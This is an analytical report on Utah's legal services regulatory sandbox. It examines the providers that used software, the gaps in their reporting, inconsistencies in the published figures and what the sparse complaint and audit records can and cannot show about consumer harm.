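No client received a service from a high-innovation provider. The court authorized only one such provider. It had permission by July 2021 and still had it in February 2023, but withdrew before January 2024 without launching.

In an August 2026 draft, the AI working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026) identified three moderate-innovation providers whose services included software: 1Law, Superlegal/Lawgeex and Rasa Legal. Other providers may have used simpler programs, because the office classified software as low innovation if it only completed legal documents and a lawyer was involved.

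1Law was among the first to enter, in August 2020. Its founder, a Utah lawyer, planned to offer free and cheap help with court documents, along with related legal advice, through chatbots, instant messages, automated interviews, nonlawyer staff and lawyers assisted by technology. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Authorization Packet* (2020) describes the intended clients as people who were getting no legal help or doing the work themselves. The company stressed employment and eviction cases, and the court allowed it to work in 16 areas of law, from immigration to domestic violence. It is still in the sandbox, although the reform committee now describes it as working in "personal injury and other legal areas". Lawyers already compete for personal injury clients because they can take a share of the winnings instead of charging in advance.

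It is unclear how closely lawyers checked 1Law's chatbots. The office's 2020 manual defined lawyer involvement so broadly that it could mean helping to write the software's scripts, reviewing a sample of its work, or being on call when the program flagged a problem. A lawyer who reviews samples might notice that a tenant misread a question six months after the script was approved, but a lawyer who only approved the script would not. The court's order did not specify which kind of involvement 1Law had to provide, and all of them led to the same moderate rating.

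Superlegal, listed together with Lawgeex, reviews contracts and remains in the sandbox. Its moderate rating means that a Utah lawyer has some part in overseeing the work, but Superlegal's notice to clients about the pilot does not state whether a lawyer reads each contract before the client gets it back. Contract review is a useful test of legal software, but there is usually more time to correct a mistake in a supply agreement than a missed defence in an eviction case.

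Chase Hertel, who drafted Rasa's sandbox application, described the company to the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform in May 2026. Rasa helps people with criminal records apply for expungement, a court order that seals or clears a record. Its "AI eligibility engine", which the meeting's minutes compare to the tax program TurboTax, assesses whether a client qualifies and helps draft the petition. Nonlawyers can advise clients after scoring at least 85% on an exam, and lawyers train and supervise them. Rasa charges $500 per matter. It refers low-income clients to legal aid and offers them a payment plan if legal aid has no room. Hertel said automation had allowed the company to serve tens of thousands of clients.

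Of the three, Rasa came closest to what the court had hoped for, a cheap service in which software did a substantial part of the legal work for people who seldom hire lawyers. Expungement also suits software, since eligibility depends largely on fixed rules about offences, sentences and waiting periods. Rasa was the only one of the three with a detailed public account of how people and software shared the work. By late August 2026 it had left the sandbox "on its own initiative", as the working group put it, without giving a reason.

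### Why so little software came

The working group's main explanation is that the sandbox was "ahead of its time". When it opened, no commercially significant large language model was available to the public, and legal software mostly assembled documents and managed workflow. The group thinks AI became good enough for complex legal tasks only in 2025. By then consumers could use it directly, and its makers had not asked anyone for authorization.

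This explains why there was nothing like an AI lawyer in 2020, but not why simpler services were also absent. A program that asks a tenant fixed questions and selects a defence by rule needs no language model, and it would have counted as high innovation if no lawyer was involved. The office expected such applications, predicting in its 2020 manual that several companies would propose giving basic legal advice through chatbots.

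The late arrival of the technology also becomes a weaker explanation after 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the number of sandbox applications reached 105 three months later. The office then stopped accepting new ones, and the court did not lift the hold until September 2024. Utah's sandbox was therefore closed to newcomers for most of the first two years in which companies could build on widely available generative AI. It reopened with stricter entry rules, and its refusal rate was soon near 90%.

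Sandbox leaders told Cornett and Bednarz that some interested companies had also stayed out because they could have offered their new service only in Utah. Software costs a lot to build and little to copy, so its makers need a large market. In the reform committee's *Legal Tech/AI and Rule 5.4 Meeting Minutes* (2025), Andrea Donahue, who directs the Innovation Office, put Utah's share of the country's population at about 1%. She was concerned that a trial in so small a state might not show how a service would work in larger markets. She also thought that even seven years was too short to develop an alternative market and gather data on it.

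Rasa expanded past the one-state limit, but it needed three legal structures to offer essentially one service. It worked under the sandbox in Utah and under an ABS licence, for nonlawyer-owned legal businesses, in Arizona. In Pennsylvania, it shared cases with other lawyers under a separate arrangement.

Delays and changing rules also deterred participation. Providers and applicants who answered Cornett and Bednarz's July 2023 survey described long, uncertain waits, unclear instructions and doubt about whether they would ever get a permanent licence. Some had discovered conflicts with other states' rules only after applying. These complaints are credible, given that the office had only about two full-time staff. But nobody has published how long applicants typically waited, and the working group's August 2026 draft still has a placeholder for the average.

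The survey is also weak evidence about the most relevant companies, because it did not include those that never applied. Of the 90 organizations it reached, 35 replied, including three that had withdrawn and one that had been unsuccessful. Low-innovation applicants faced the same queue and uncertainty, yet their numbers more than doubled between July 2021 and February 2023. Delay may still have been harder on software companies, since a software start-up may have no income until it launches, while a law firm seeking an investor can keep earning fees as it waits. But delay is unlikely to be the main reason that so few software companies took part.

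The best explanation is that many of them did not need the sandbox. SixFifty, a legal technology company first associated with the law firm Wilson Sonsini, was an early applicant but operates entirely outside the programme. Ransom Wydner, who used to work there, discussed its approach with the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform. SixFifty relies on a disclaimer that its service is not legal advice, that AI can make mistakes and is no substitute for a lawyer, and that using the service does not create attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. Whether a disclaimer makes such a service lawful is open to dispute, particularly if the software applies the law to a customer's facts or drafts documents. But regulators seldom bring cases over the unauthorised practice of law, and a company that accepts the risk can sell in many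 states without waiting for approval, sending monthly data or paying for audits.

The three software companies that joined each had a reason unrelated to their software. Nonlawyers owned more than half of 1Law, and Superlegal discloses nonlawyer ownership or fee-sharing. Hertel told the committee that Rasa depended on outside investment. It had recently raised $5 million, and engineers who work on language models cost $300,000 to $400,000 a year and expect a share in the company. Since these companies also relied on lawyers, their ownership or fee arrangements could have exposed those lawyers to discipline under Rule 5.4, and a website disclaimer would not have protected them.

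A company that uses no lawyers has much less to gain from the sandbox. Rule 5.4 does not apply to it, so the sandbox can offer it only protection from enforcement against the unauthorized practice of law, which is already rare. In return, Utah asked such a company to accept its heaviest supervision. Three companies are too few to prove that this trade-off kept others away, but it would explain why some software entered at the moderate level while no one entered at the high level, where regulators would have learned the most about AI.

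Even the ownership waiver may not be enough to keep a company in the sandbox. Hertel described several ways Rasa could operate without the waiver, including sharing cases with other lawyers, selling access plans as Rocket Lawyer and LegalZoom do, and setting up a separate company to run the business side of a lawyer-owned firm. Rasa had left the sandbox within four months.

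## What providers reported and what was published

Companies in the sandbox had to send the Innovation Office a record of every service they delivered. The court used these records, along with complaints and audits, to look for harm to clients.

### What a provider had to report

Cornett and Bednarz list the fields that providers had to fill in as of February 2025.

| Reported for each service | What it could reveal |
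|---|---|
| Start date, end date and status | How long help took, and how many clients gave up partway |
| Service sought and service received | Whether clients got the help they came for |
| Legal area and specific legal issue | Which problems attracted providers and which they avoided |
| Service method | Whether a lawyer, a nonlawyer or software did the work |
| Amount paid | Whether new kinds of provider were cheaper |
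| Legal outcome | Whether the client got a good result |
| Complaints | Problems that clients noticed and took the trouble to report |

Providers also passed on their clients' survey answers. The reported fields are most useful in combination. For example, if tenants repeatedly asked for help answering an eviction suit but paid for a debt consultation instead, an analyst could notice before anyone complained. The Utah Supreme Court told the state bar in 2023 that the office looked for such mismatches every month.

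Reporting intervals ranged from one month to six, but some businesses once had to report more often. According to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Activity Report* (2022), which covers the sandbox up to December 2021, law firms with at least 50% nonlawyer ownership had to report monthly at that time. After the office merged its two lowest levels, these firms had to report only quarterly.

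The list has no field for a client's income or location. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation must have had some information about location, because its *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) reported sandbox services in 27 of Utah's 29 counties, including 15 of the 17 with fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents. But a county was counted even if it had only one client, and without income data nobody could tell whether providers were reaching people who couldn't afford a lawyer. The pilot was meant to test whether new rules would improve access to justice, but Nick Stiles, the Utah judiciary's appellate courts administrator, said in an announcement by IAALS that the court collected data to regulate providers, not to study access to justice.

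### What the fields missed about software

These fields suit a human adviser better than a program. A company can replace its software overnight, but the list does not include which version served each client. If tenants' results got worse in June, the office might notice the decline without learning that the company had installed a new model in May. Providers also did not have to send error logs, which could show how often the program crashed, misread an answer or produced a draft that failed its own checks.

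The most serious omission is how often a person corrected the software. In a moderate-innovation service, a lawyer helped control quality, so a good outcome might be due to the lawyer, the program or both. The program might have been ready to work alone if the lawyer changed one draft in 500, but not if the lawyer rewrote one in three. A regulator needs the correction rate to decide whether software can move to the next stage of a trial with less supervision.

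The list also has no field for what happened to clients later. An eviction case may be over in weeks, but a mistake in a will can go unnoticed until the client dies, and a bad contract clause may do no damage until the parties have a dispute. For wills and contracts, the "legal outcome" at closing may mean only that the client received a document.

The office did not add special requirements for software. When the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation (2020) recommended LawHQ, a company that planned to use software with a lawyer involved, it attached the standard reporting requirements for moderate risk. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, in its *Regulatory Relief Process*, asks companies with generative AI products for the test cases they used to look for failures. The legal sandbox opened before such products were common, and more reporting would have burdened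 small providers. Still, reporting a version number and whether a lawyer changed the draft would have added very little work.

### What the public saw

The office prepared two monthly reports, a detailed one for the court and a public one that left out proprietary information. Businesses had asked in 2019 for their prices, sales and performance figures to stay private, and most of that information did. Cornett and Bednarz typically found 40 to 45 figures in a public report, mostly counts of applications, providers, clients, services and complaints. They list none on prices or legal outcomes. The Utah Supreme Court did disclose an average price of $162 per service in March 2023, but that average covers services ranging from business filings to immigration cases, so it cannot show whether software was cheaper than a lawyer doing the same job.

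The December 2021 report contains numerical thresholds for harm, which the court's orders and letters do not. If more than 25% of a provider's customers made harm-related complaints, the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation would treat this as a significant warning and might recommend suspension. A rate of 11% to 25% would put the provider on watch, and 10% or less was "reasonable risk". The office based these levels on studies in which experts found errors in a fifth to a quarter of lawyers' cases. The comparison is weak because experts find errors by reading files, while many clients never learn that anything went wrong, so a provider could make far more mistakes than a typical lawyer and stay below 10%. Cornett and Bednarz's account of the 2024 manual includes no such percentages.

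Even limited reports were useful to outsiders. The trial lawyer Jeffrey Eisenberg objected that the court did not seem to hold nonlawyer owners to the duties lawyers have towards clients. He used the August 2022 report to show that only 26 of 47 approved providers were reporting data.

The office published reports for 38 of the 41 months from October 2020 to February 2024. It skipped January and April 2023 and stopped after January 2024. In early 2025 it removed the whole archive from its website without giving a reason, put up a single table with some of the same figures, and announced that future reports would be annual. It has since gone back to posting monthly figures, but it posts fewer figures than before, and the past reports are still missing.

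The original standing order required a public report only once a year, so for most of the pilot the office published more than it had to. Cornett and Bednarz suggest that detailed monthly updates had become hard to sustain without more resources. This could explain why new reports stopped but not why old ones disappeared, since leaving a file online takes no work. When the court ordered most providers in September 2024 to leave unless they could show that they served Utahns in need, the latest public report was already eight months old.

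The office also replaces a provider's authorization packet with a termination order or similar document when the provider leaves. The public record is therefore least detailed for the providers that failed or gave up, the ones other regulators would have most reason to study.

### Software and people in the same category

Providers reported the method used for each service, but both of the office's published categories mixed software with people, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software did. The office also did not break complaints down by method.

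The providers' permissions also do not show how much they used software. In December 2021, nine of the 14 moderate-innovation providers had permission to use software for more than completing documents, and five of the nine had launched. Both numbers are higher than the three software providers the reform committee's working group named in 2026, but a provider with permission to use software did not necessarily use it. Five of the nine could also use human nonlawyers, so even separate totals for each provider would not have distinguished the software's work from theirs.

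The office seems to have counted software separately at first. When the total had just passed 3,000 services, IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* reported that software working with a lawyer accounted for more than 550 of them. It is unclear whether this figure includes simple document software.

The December 2021 report also names the only high-innovation provider the court ever admitted, AAA Fair Credit. It planned to have human nonlawyers help people with money, healthcare and public benefits problems without a lawyer's involvement. So even if its service had launched, the sandbox would have produced no data on software working without a lawyer.

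### A small office with a large job

Some providers told Cornett and Bednarz that the reporting requirements were unclear or inconsistent, and one called them the hardest part of participating. In February 2025, the posted manual still omitted a client survey question that the court had made compulsory almost two years earlier. The sandbox's leaders had trouble deciding which measures would show whether the programme worked.

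Very few people were available to sort this out. At launch the court hired a director, a data analyst and administrative help on contract. In October 2022, according to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation, data contractors were still handling daily operations because the office had been late to hire a senior research analyst. After the 2023 move to the bar, the plan was for one data analyst and one full-time director. The director would prepare applications, draft the monthly report, tell the committee about complaints and violations, take its minutes and host its meetings.

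The volunteer committee had five members in March 2023. The Utah Supreme Court described one of them, Thomas Clarke of the National Center for State Courts, as an expert on court policies, technology and regulation, so the working group slightly overstated the problem when it said that vetting had included no technology experts. But one part-time volunteer cannot replace staff who can test a program, and nobody in the office had that job.

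### Figures that do not add up

Cornett and Bednarz break down the running total of services at six dates, both by the provider's innovation level and by who delivered the service. Two of the 12 breakdowns do not add up correctly.

| Date | Published total | Sum by innovation level | Sum by who delivered the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 60,798 | 63,572 | 60,798 |
| January 2024 | 76,216 | 76,216 | 74,216 |

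For January 2024, Cornett and Bednarz give 60,284 services by lawyers and document software and 13,932 by nonlawyers and other software, which together are 2,000 short of the total. The breakdown by level matches the total, so one of these two figures is probably wrong. The second is more likely to be wrong, because changing it to 15,932 would fix the sum and match the shares of 79% and 21% in their text. They also write that lawyers had delivered at least 80% of services since July 2021, which would fit better if the first figure were 62,284, but the exact percentages are better evidence than this general remark.

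The missing 2,000 services affect the trend most. If the count is 15,932, nonlawyers and software delivered 21% of all services to date instead of 18%, and about 41% of those added since July 2023 instead of 28%. That would mean new kinds of provider were growing quickly just before the public reports stopped.

The July 2023 breakdown by innovation level gives 29,449 low-innovation and 34,123 moderate-innovation services, which together exceed the total by 2,774. No other published figure shows which of the two is wrong. If only one is wrong, moderate-innovation providers had delivered a majority of services, either 52% or 56%.

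A larger discrepancy is in the kinds of legal problem that providers handled. In Cornett and Bednarz's ranking for December 2021, end-of-life planning comes first and military matters do not appear. In the office's own report for that month, military and veterans' benefits come first with 43% of services, and end-of-life planning is fourth with 8%. Military work's sudden appearance in the rankings in September 2022 is therefore probably due to an error in the evaluation or a change in how the office sorted its data, and the earlier rankings are unreliable. The two sources also disagree about how many applications the office had received by December 2021. Cornett and Bednarz give 59, but the office's figure of 54 matches its breakdown of what happened to the applications.

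The office made mistakes too. It wrote that the four largest subjects made up 73% of services, but its own percentages for them add up to 81%. It also gave 12,721 as the total for both services that clients had sought and services that providers had delivered, although it collected these in separate fields and a client may ask for help and never get it.

These errors don't change the general finding that lawyers did most of the programme's work. But readers could correct the December 2021 figures only because a copy of that report is still on IAALS's website, so they can't do the same for months whose reports are no longer available.

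### How IAALS evaluated the sandbox

IAALS's interim evaluation has four parts: background, the programme's operation, its results, and an estimate of its social and economic value. It covers August 2020 to February 2025, although its monthly figures end in January 2024. For the results, the team copied figures by hand from the 38 public reports, surveyed providers and applicants, and studied court orders, letters, manuals and web pages. In September 2023 and October 2024, they also interviewed six people who had helped develop or govern the sandbox.

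Cornett and Bednarz do not mention in their methods any access to the providers' individual service records. Their statistics came from the same reports that anyone could have downloaded before 2025, so they could not separate software from people either. They did not interview clients or compare them with similar people who had no help. Comparable data on ordinary lawyers was not available. They describe the work as a guide to improving the programme, with a final judgement to follow when the pilot ends.

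IAALS also had a stake in the outcome. It calls itself an "independent third-party evaluator" in its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*, but it had published the model for the sandbox and agreed to give the Innovation Office in-kind support at the start. Lucy Ricca, one of the model's two authors, went on to run the office and later sat on the committee. She also co-wrote Stanford's study of Utah and Arizona, according to LawNext's *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022). The two main outside assessments therefore both have close ties to the sandbox's designers.

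These ties do not seem to have led the evaluators to hide bad news. They criticize the outdated manual, the missing archive and the thin staffing, and their most likely arithmetic error makes the sandbox look less innovative than it was. Cornett and Bednarz are more generous in their conclusion, where they credit the sandbox with the capacity to "maintain consumer protection", although they describe the data on service quality as "extremely limited". The standing order allows the office to share aggregate, anonymized data with outside researchers under an agreement with the court. If the office has kept the providers' records, a team that did not help design the sandbox could still count the software services separately and compare their prices, outcomes and complaints with those of human advisers.

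## What the complaint records show

As of January 2024, the Innovation Office had received 14 complaints about the 76,216 services delivered in the sandbox. Nine alleged one of the three consumer harms the sandbox regulates. Apart from three audits, these complaints are the only published evidence about the quality of the services. Supporters have cited the low numbers since 2021 as a sign that the sandbox is safe.

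### Errors in the published figures

Cornett and Bednarz took the figures from the office's activity report and express them as three rates. The first, one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services, is correct. The second, one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, implies 19 complaints, but the total of 14 gives one per 5,444. The third puts complaints at less than 0.01% of services, which is too low. The share is 0.018% if there were 14 complaints and 0.025% if there were 19, and the nine harm-related complaints alone come to 0.012%.

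The total of 14 is probably out of date. The Utah Supreme Court had reported 14 complaints in March 2023, seven of them harm-related. The office probably received five more in the next ten months, two of them harm-related, and updated the rate but not the total. If it received none, it must have reclassified two old complaints as harm-related. That is possible, since as late as September 2024 the court was putting off a decision on the committee's proposed rubric for classifying complaints.

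Complaints were rare on either count, but it is harder to find out what they were about. Cornett and Bednarz collected the nature of each complaint from the office's monthly reports, but their discussion of service quality does not break the nine down by type of harm, area of law or provider. An unnecessary company filing and a missed immigration deadline would each count as one complaint. The other complaints might also include serious ones, such as those about excessive bills, which did not count as a regulated harm.

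No newer count is public. The AI working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, citing the IAALS evaluation, wrote in its August 2026 draft that complaints about "medium-innovation" providers were very low relative to their services. But that evaluation's rates cover all providers, including law firms with outside investors, so they don't support a claim about only the providers that used nonlawyers and software.

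### Why the rate fell

Complaints became rarer, relative to services, as the sandbox grew.

| Date | Services to date | Complaints | Harm-related complaints | Services per complaint | Services per harm-related complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 3,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| June 2022 | About 23,000 | About 11 | Unknown | 2,123 | Unknown |
| March 2023 | Over 40,000 | 14 | 7 | About 2,900 | About 5,700 |
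| January 2024 | 76,216 | 14 or 19 | 9 | 5,444 or 4,011 | 8,468 |

The July 2021 complaint counts are calculated from the rates IAALS published that year. For June 2022, LawNext gives only the rate, which comes from the Stanford study of Utah and Arizona. The number of services is estimated from the office's totals for December 2021 and July 2022.

The rate in the table fell by more than a factor of five in two and a half years. Providers may well have made their services safer, but the rate could have fallen a good deal even if they had not.

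Part of the fall in the harm-related complaint rate comes from counting services instead of clients. In July 2021, about 2,500 clients had received 3,000 services, or 1.2 each. By March 2023, 24,000 clients had received more than 40,000, or about 1.7 each. A business owner who orders five filings adds five services to the total but will probably complain only once. Between those dates, harm-related complaints fell by a factor of 3.8 per service but 2.7 per client, from one in 1,250 clients to one in about 3,400.

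The mix of services also changed. Business matters grew from 22% of services in July 2021 to 40% in March 2023, while marriage and family matters fell from 15% to no more than 6%. A custody dispute is much more likely to leave someone unhappy than a company registration.

Many clients had also had little time to discover a problem. Slightly more than half of the services counted in January 2024 dated from the previous 13 months. A fast-growing programme always has many recent clients, so its current complaint rate will understate the eventual one.

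The drop in harm-related complaints could be due to chance, because the numbers are small. Roughly the first 40,000 services drew seven such complaints, and the next 36,000 drew two. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable to the later period would still occur about 12% of the time.

### From complaints to harmed clients

The Poisson distribution is the usual way to measure the role of chance in a count of rare events. It gives the probability of each possible count when the average is known and the events are independent. For nine harm-related complaints, the 95% interval for the underlying average runs from about 4.1 to 17.1. Over 76,216 services, that is between about one complaint per 18,500 services and one per 4,500.

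This interval describes how often clients complain. Any estimate of how often they are harmed depends heavily on what share of harmed clients complain, and no one has published that figure for the sandbox.

| Share of harmed clients who complain | Harmed clients implied by nine complaints | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 1 in 8,468 |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 1 in 847 |
| 1 in 50 | 450 | 1 in 169 |
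| 1 in 200 | 1,800 | 1 in 42 |

If one harmed client in 50 complains, the Poisson interval implies a harm rate between about 1 in 370 and 1 in 89. The assumed share of harmed clients who complain affects the estimate much more than chance does, changing it by a factor of 200 across the table, compared with about four between the ends of the interval. These estimates also treat all nine complaints as well founded. The office had classed them as related to potential harm, so the true figures would be lower if some clients were mistaken.

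One in 50 is an assumption, but data on wills provide a rough check. The court reported that end-of-life planning made up 6% of services by March 2023, or about 2,400. The English investigation of 2011 had found errors in about a quarter of wills, whether or not a lawyer wrote them. If Utah's providers had the same error rate, about 600 of their clients had faulty documents. The office had received only seven harm-related complaints across all subjects, so at most one in 86 of those clients had complained. Utah's providers may have been more careful than the English ones, and not every end-of-life service produces a will, but the comparison suggests that one in 50 isn't especially pessimistic.

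The office's early 10% threshold for harm-related complaints was poorly suited to the evidence. Applied to the whole sandbox in March 2023, it would have allowed 2,400 complaints, and there were seven. If only one harmed client in 50 complains, a provider could harm all its clients and draw complaints from just 2% of them, well within the range the office considered reasonable.

### Why a harmed client might say nothing

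One of the three regulated harms, failing to exercise a legal right, is especially hard for a client to notice. A tenant who had a defence but never heard of it will probably think the landlord had the better case. To complain, the tenant would first have to learn about the defence from someone else.

Screening tools can cause harm that is even harder to see. If a program like Rasa's wrongly told someone they were ineligible to have a criminal record cleared, the person would most likely accept the answer. No failed petition or angry judge would reveal the mistake.

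A client may die before anyone finds a mistake in their will. Someone who made a will through a sandbox provider at 60 could easily live another 25 years, but the sandbox closes in August 2027. Most of the mistakes in those 2,400 end-of-life services, if there are any, will surface after the sandbox office has closed, so it won't count them.

Clients who notice a problem have little to gain from reporting it. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation does not resolve disputes, so a client who wants a refund would do better to ask the company directly. The office's complaint form also warns that it may share the information with the company, and clients whose cases are still open may not want to antagonize the people handling them.

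The court's figures cover only complaints reported to the Innovation Office, and some may also have gone elsewhere. Lawyers in the sandbox delivered about four-fifths of the services and remained subject to ordinary professional discipline. A client angry with a lawyer might reasonably have complained to the state bar without knowing the office existed.

Providers had to pass on complaints they received directly, and the Utah Supreme Court's original order also required them to report any unforeseen harm they became aware of. These requirements should have caught some problems that clients never took to the regulator. But they relied on a company to decide that an unhappy customer had made a complaint, and to report it to an office that could suspend the company.

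The Utah State Bar now has a separate form for general feedback, which could pick up problems that clients don't think of as harm. It is addressed only to clients of the seven providers it lists. Clients of the dozens of providers that have left can still file a complaint, but nobody is inviting their feedback, even though they have had the most time to find out how the service worked out.

### The dispute over what the record means

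IAALS, a supporter of the sandbox, wrote in 2021 that the data "proves those fears unfounded", referring to predictions that nonlawyers would harm consumers. The data was encouraging, but it couldn't refute those predictions. It showed two harm-related complaints in about 3,000 services, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 in 12,400 to 1 in 415. That was consistent with a complaint rate 20 times as high as the one recorded in 2024. It was also too early for many clients to have discovered a mistake.

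According to LawNext, the 2022 Stanford study concluded, with caveats, that the reforms did not "appear to pose a substantial risk of consumer harm", because providers in Utah and Arizona did not draw substantially more complaints than lawyers. Arizona had received no complaints about its providers.

The court took a similar view in March 2023, when it wrote of "promising data that suggests a lack of consumer harm". The office had investigated all seven harm-related complaints and concluded that the providers had resolved each one to everyone's satisfaction. This is good evidence that providers responded to clients who complained, but those clients may still have been harmed. A tenant, for example, might be satisfied with a refund and still have lost the chance to fight an eviction. The complaints also leave out any clients who had a problem but didn't report it.

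Critics objected that a complaint link on a website was too passive. The court partly agreed and required client surveys, because it thought asking clients directly might produce "more complete data on consumer harm". Each emailed survey was to include another link to the complaint form, and the committee was to hear of any harm-related complaint immediately.

Complaints seem to have become rarer after the change. The likely total of 19 means five complaints in the next 36,000 services or so, about one in 7,200, compared with one in 2,900 before. If many clients had kept quiet only because they overlooked the link on the website, email reminders should have increased complaints. The decrease would therefore support the supporters' case if clients had actually received the emails, but it is unclear when providers began sending them. A reminder also can't help clients who don't know that anything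 is wrong.

The critics were therefore right that complaint counts are a weak measure, but they had no evidence of widespread harm either. A programme could receive nine complaints whether it was very safe or had harmed hundreds of people.

### No comparable record for lawyers

Settling the dispute would require data on how often clients of ordinary lawyers complain of the same harms, but Cornett and Bednarz note that nobody systematically tracks this. The state bar receives complaints about lawyers, but the working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform considered them a poor comparison. The sandbox had a complaint line for a small number of companies, while complaints about thousands of ordinary lawyers are scattered among bar complaints, disciplinary cases and malpractice suits, with no central record.

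The records also measure different things. A bar complaint generally accuses a lawyer of breaking a conduct rule, while the sandbox form covers poor results and unsuitable services. A lawyer can give bad advice without breaking a rule, and some rule violations don't affect the client's result. There is also no count of all the services that lawyers deliver, so nobody can calculate their complaint rate per service. The Stanford study's comparison with lawyers is therefore much less informative than it sounds.

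The lack of a baseline is a bigger obstacle than the small number of complaints. Suppose ordinary lawyers were known to draw one harm-related complaint per 8,468 services through an identical form. Over 76,216 services, they would average nine complaints and receive 15 or more only about 4% of the time. If sandbox services were twice as likely to lead to a complaint, they would average 18 and receive 15 or more about 79% of the time. The sandbox was therefore large enough to have a good chance of revealing a doubled complaint rate, had a baseline existed.

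A baseline from ordinary law firms would also reduce the problem of unreported harm. A tenant whose lawyer misses a defence is no more likely to notice than one whose nonlawyer adviser does. As long as harmed clients in both groups complain equally often, the ratio of the two complaint rates can still indicate which group is harmed more often, even if most harm goes unreported. The state Supreme Court regulates every lawyer in Utah, so it could have asked a sample of ordinary law firms to post the same complaint link and count their services.

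The court's own principles required it to judge risk against existing legal help, which it could not do without such a comparison. The working group put "Lack of Consumer Harm" in the heading of its discussion of complaints, but was more cautious in the text: "It is not possible to glean much from an absence of data or experiences."

### Almost no evidence about software

The sandbox had a partial baseline, because people helped by its lawyers could use the same complaint form as those helped by its nonlawyers or software. The office had the data to compare the two groups but did not publish a comparison.

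The complaint rate for the 13,932 services that Cornett and Bednarz attribute to nonlawyers and software depends on how many of the nine complaints concerned those services. If complaints were equally common in both groups, about two did. If all nine did, the rate was one in 1,548, more than five times the published average. If none did, the underlying rate could still have been as high as about one in 4,650, at the 95% confidence level. Even a breakdown of complaints between the two groups would not have separated the software from human nonlawyers.

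The only separate figure for software is IAALS's July 2021 count of just over 550 services. Even if neither of the two harm-related complaints at that time was about software, a true rate of one complaint in about 180 software services would still be possible at the same confidence level. The lawyers involved in those services may also have caught mistakes before clients saw them.

No service that used software without a lawyer ever launched, so there is no complaint rate for that kind of service. The sandbox's complaint rate of one in 8,468 came mostly from lawyers' work, so it is not evidence that autonomous legal software is safe.

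The figure would be hard to generalize even if some software had run alone, because the Poisson calculation assumes that complaints are independent, and a single software fault can affect many clients. A program that misreads one kind of lease could go a long time without a complaint and then harm many tenants at once, so a low average from the earlier period would give little warning.

Complaints would also be slow to reveal harm. If each harmed client has a one in 50 chance of complaining, the first complaint comes, on average, from the 50th person harmed. At that rate, the software has about a 13% chance of harming 100 people before anyone complains. A popular program could harm that many people in a day, and the tenants among them would start to complain only after losing their cases.

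## Audits, surveys and estimates of benefit

Auditors read clients' files, so they can find mistakes that clients never noticed. But Cornett and Bednarz found that the Innovation Office had carried out only three audits.

### Three audits

All three audits covered moderate-innovation providers. According to the office's January 2024 report, the auditors found no evidence of "material or substantial harm to consumers" and judged the services at least satisfactory. Cornett and Bednarz do not name the providers, count the smaller mistakes or say whether software did any of the work.

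A clean audit is more reassuring when the auditors have read more files. If a share *p* of a provider's files contains a serious failure, the chance that *n* random files contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the usual 20 files, that chance is 5% when the failure rate is about 14%, so 14% is the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after a clean audit.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. If *n* cases contain no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

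| Files read, with no failures | Rule of three | Exact upper limit | Chance of missing a 5% failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 5% | 55% |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% | Under 0.1% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

If each audit covered 20 files, the auditors read 60 in total. The upper limit on the three providers' average failure rate would then be about 5%, although the limit for any one provider would be 14%. Moderate-innovation providers had delivered 43,900 services by January 2024, so the auditors would have seen about one in 730.

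These calculations assume random samples, but providers gather their own files. A company with 30 closed files that could choose which 20 to send might leave out 10 bad ones. The auditors would then see no bad files, even though the company had failed a third of its clients. The office could prevent this by asking for a numbered list of closed files and drawing 20 at random.

Even a random sample can easily miss a software fault that affects only one kind of case. Suppose a program mishandles a type of lease that makes up 2% of its work. A random sample of 20 files would include no such lease about two-thirds of the time. Auditors would be more likely to find the fault if they also deliberately picked unusual cases.

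### How providers rated themselves

In their July 2023 survey, Cornett and Bednarz asked providers and applicants to list up to seven goals for joining the sandbox and to rate their progress on each. They report 35 replies in their methods section but 36 in their discussion of the goals.

Respondents listed 156 goals, and the published results cover ratings for 102. Respondents thought they had done at least as well as expected on 76% of the rated goals, and better than expected on 45%. Cornett and Bednarz treat this as a sign of progress towards the court's objectives, because many respondents wanted to make legal help cheaper or reach people who lacked it.

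Respondents chose the goals, set the expectations and graded the results themselves. One wanted to begin "a successful marketing strategy", which counts as much in the total as helping victims of violence understand protective orders. Another hoped to automate services where software could match a competent expert. It would be useful to know whether that worked, but the published figures don't separate goals by type.

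More than a third of the goals have no rating. Seven respondents were still waiting for authorization, which may explain some of the gaps. If respondents had met none of the unrated goals, their success rate would be about 50% instead of 76%.

### What clients thought

Client surveys could have provided a check on these self-assessments. The court has required providers to conduct them since March 2023, but no results appear to be public. Cornett and Bednarz, whose evaluation runs to February 2025, report none.

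Survey results would have shown whether clients liked a service, but people without legal training can easily trust legal advice too much. In *LawCompass* (2026), developers asked people with and without legal backgrounds to try their legal research system on three tasks. Users without legal backgrounds rated the trustworthiness of its evidence 4.5 out of 5 on average, while legally trained users rated it 3.8. The two groups' ratings differed more on trustworthiness than on anything else they rated.

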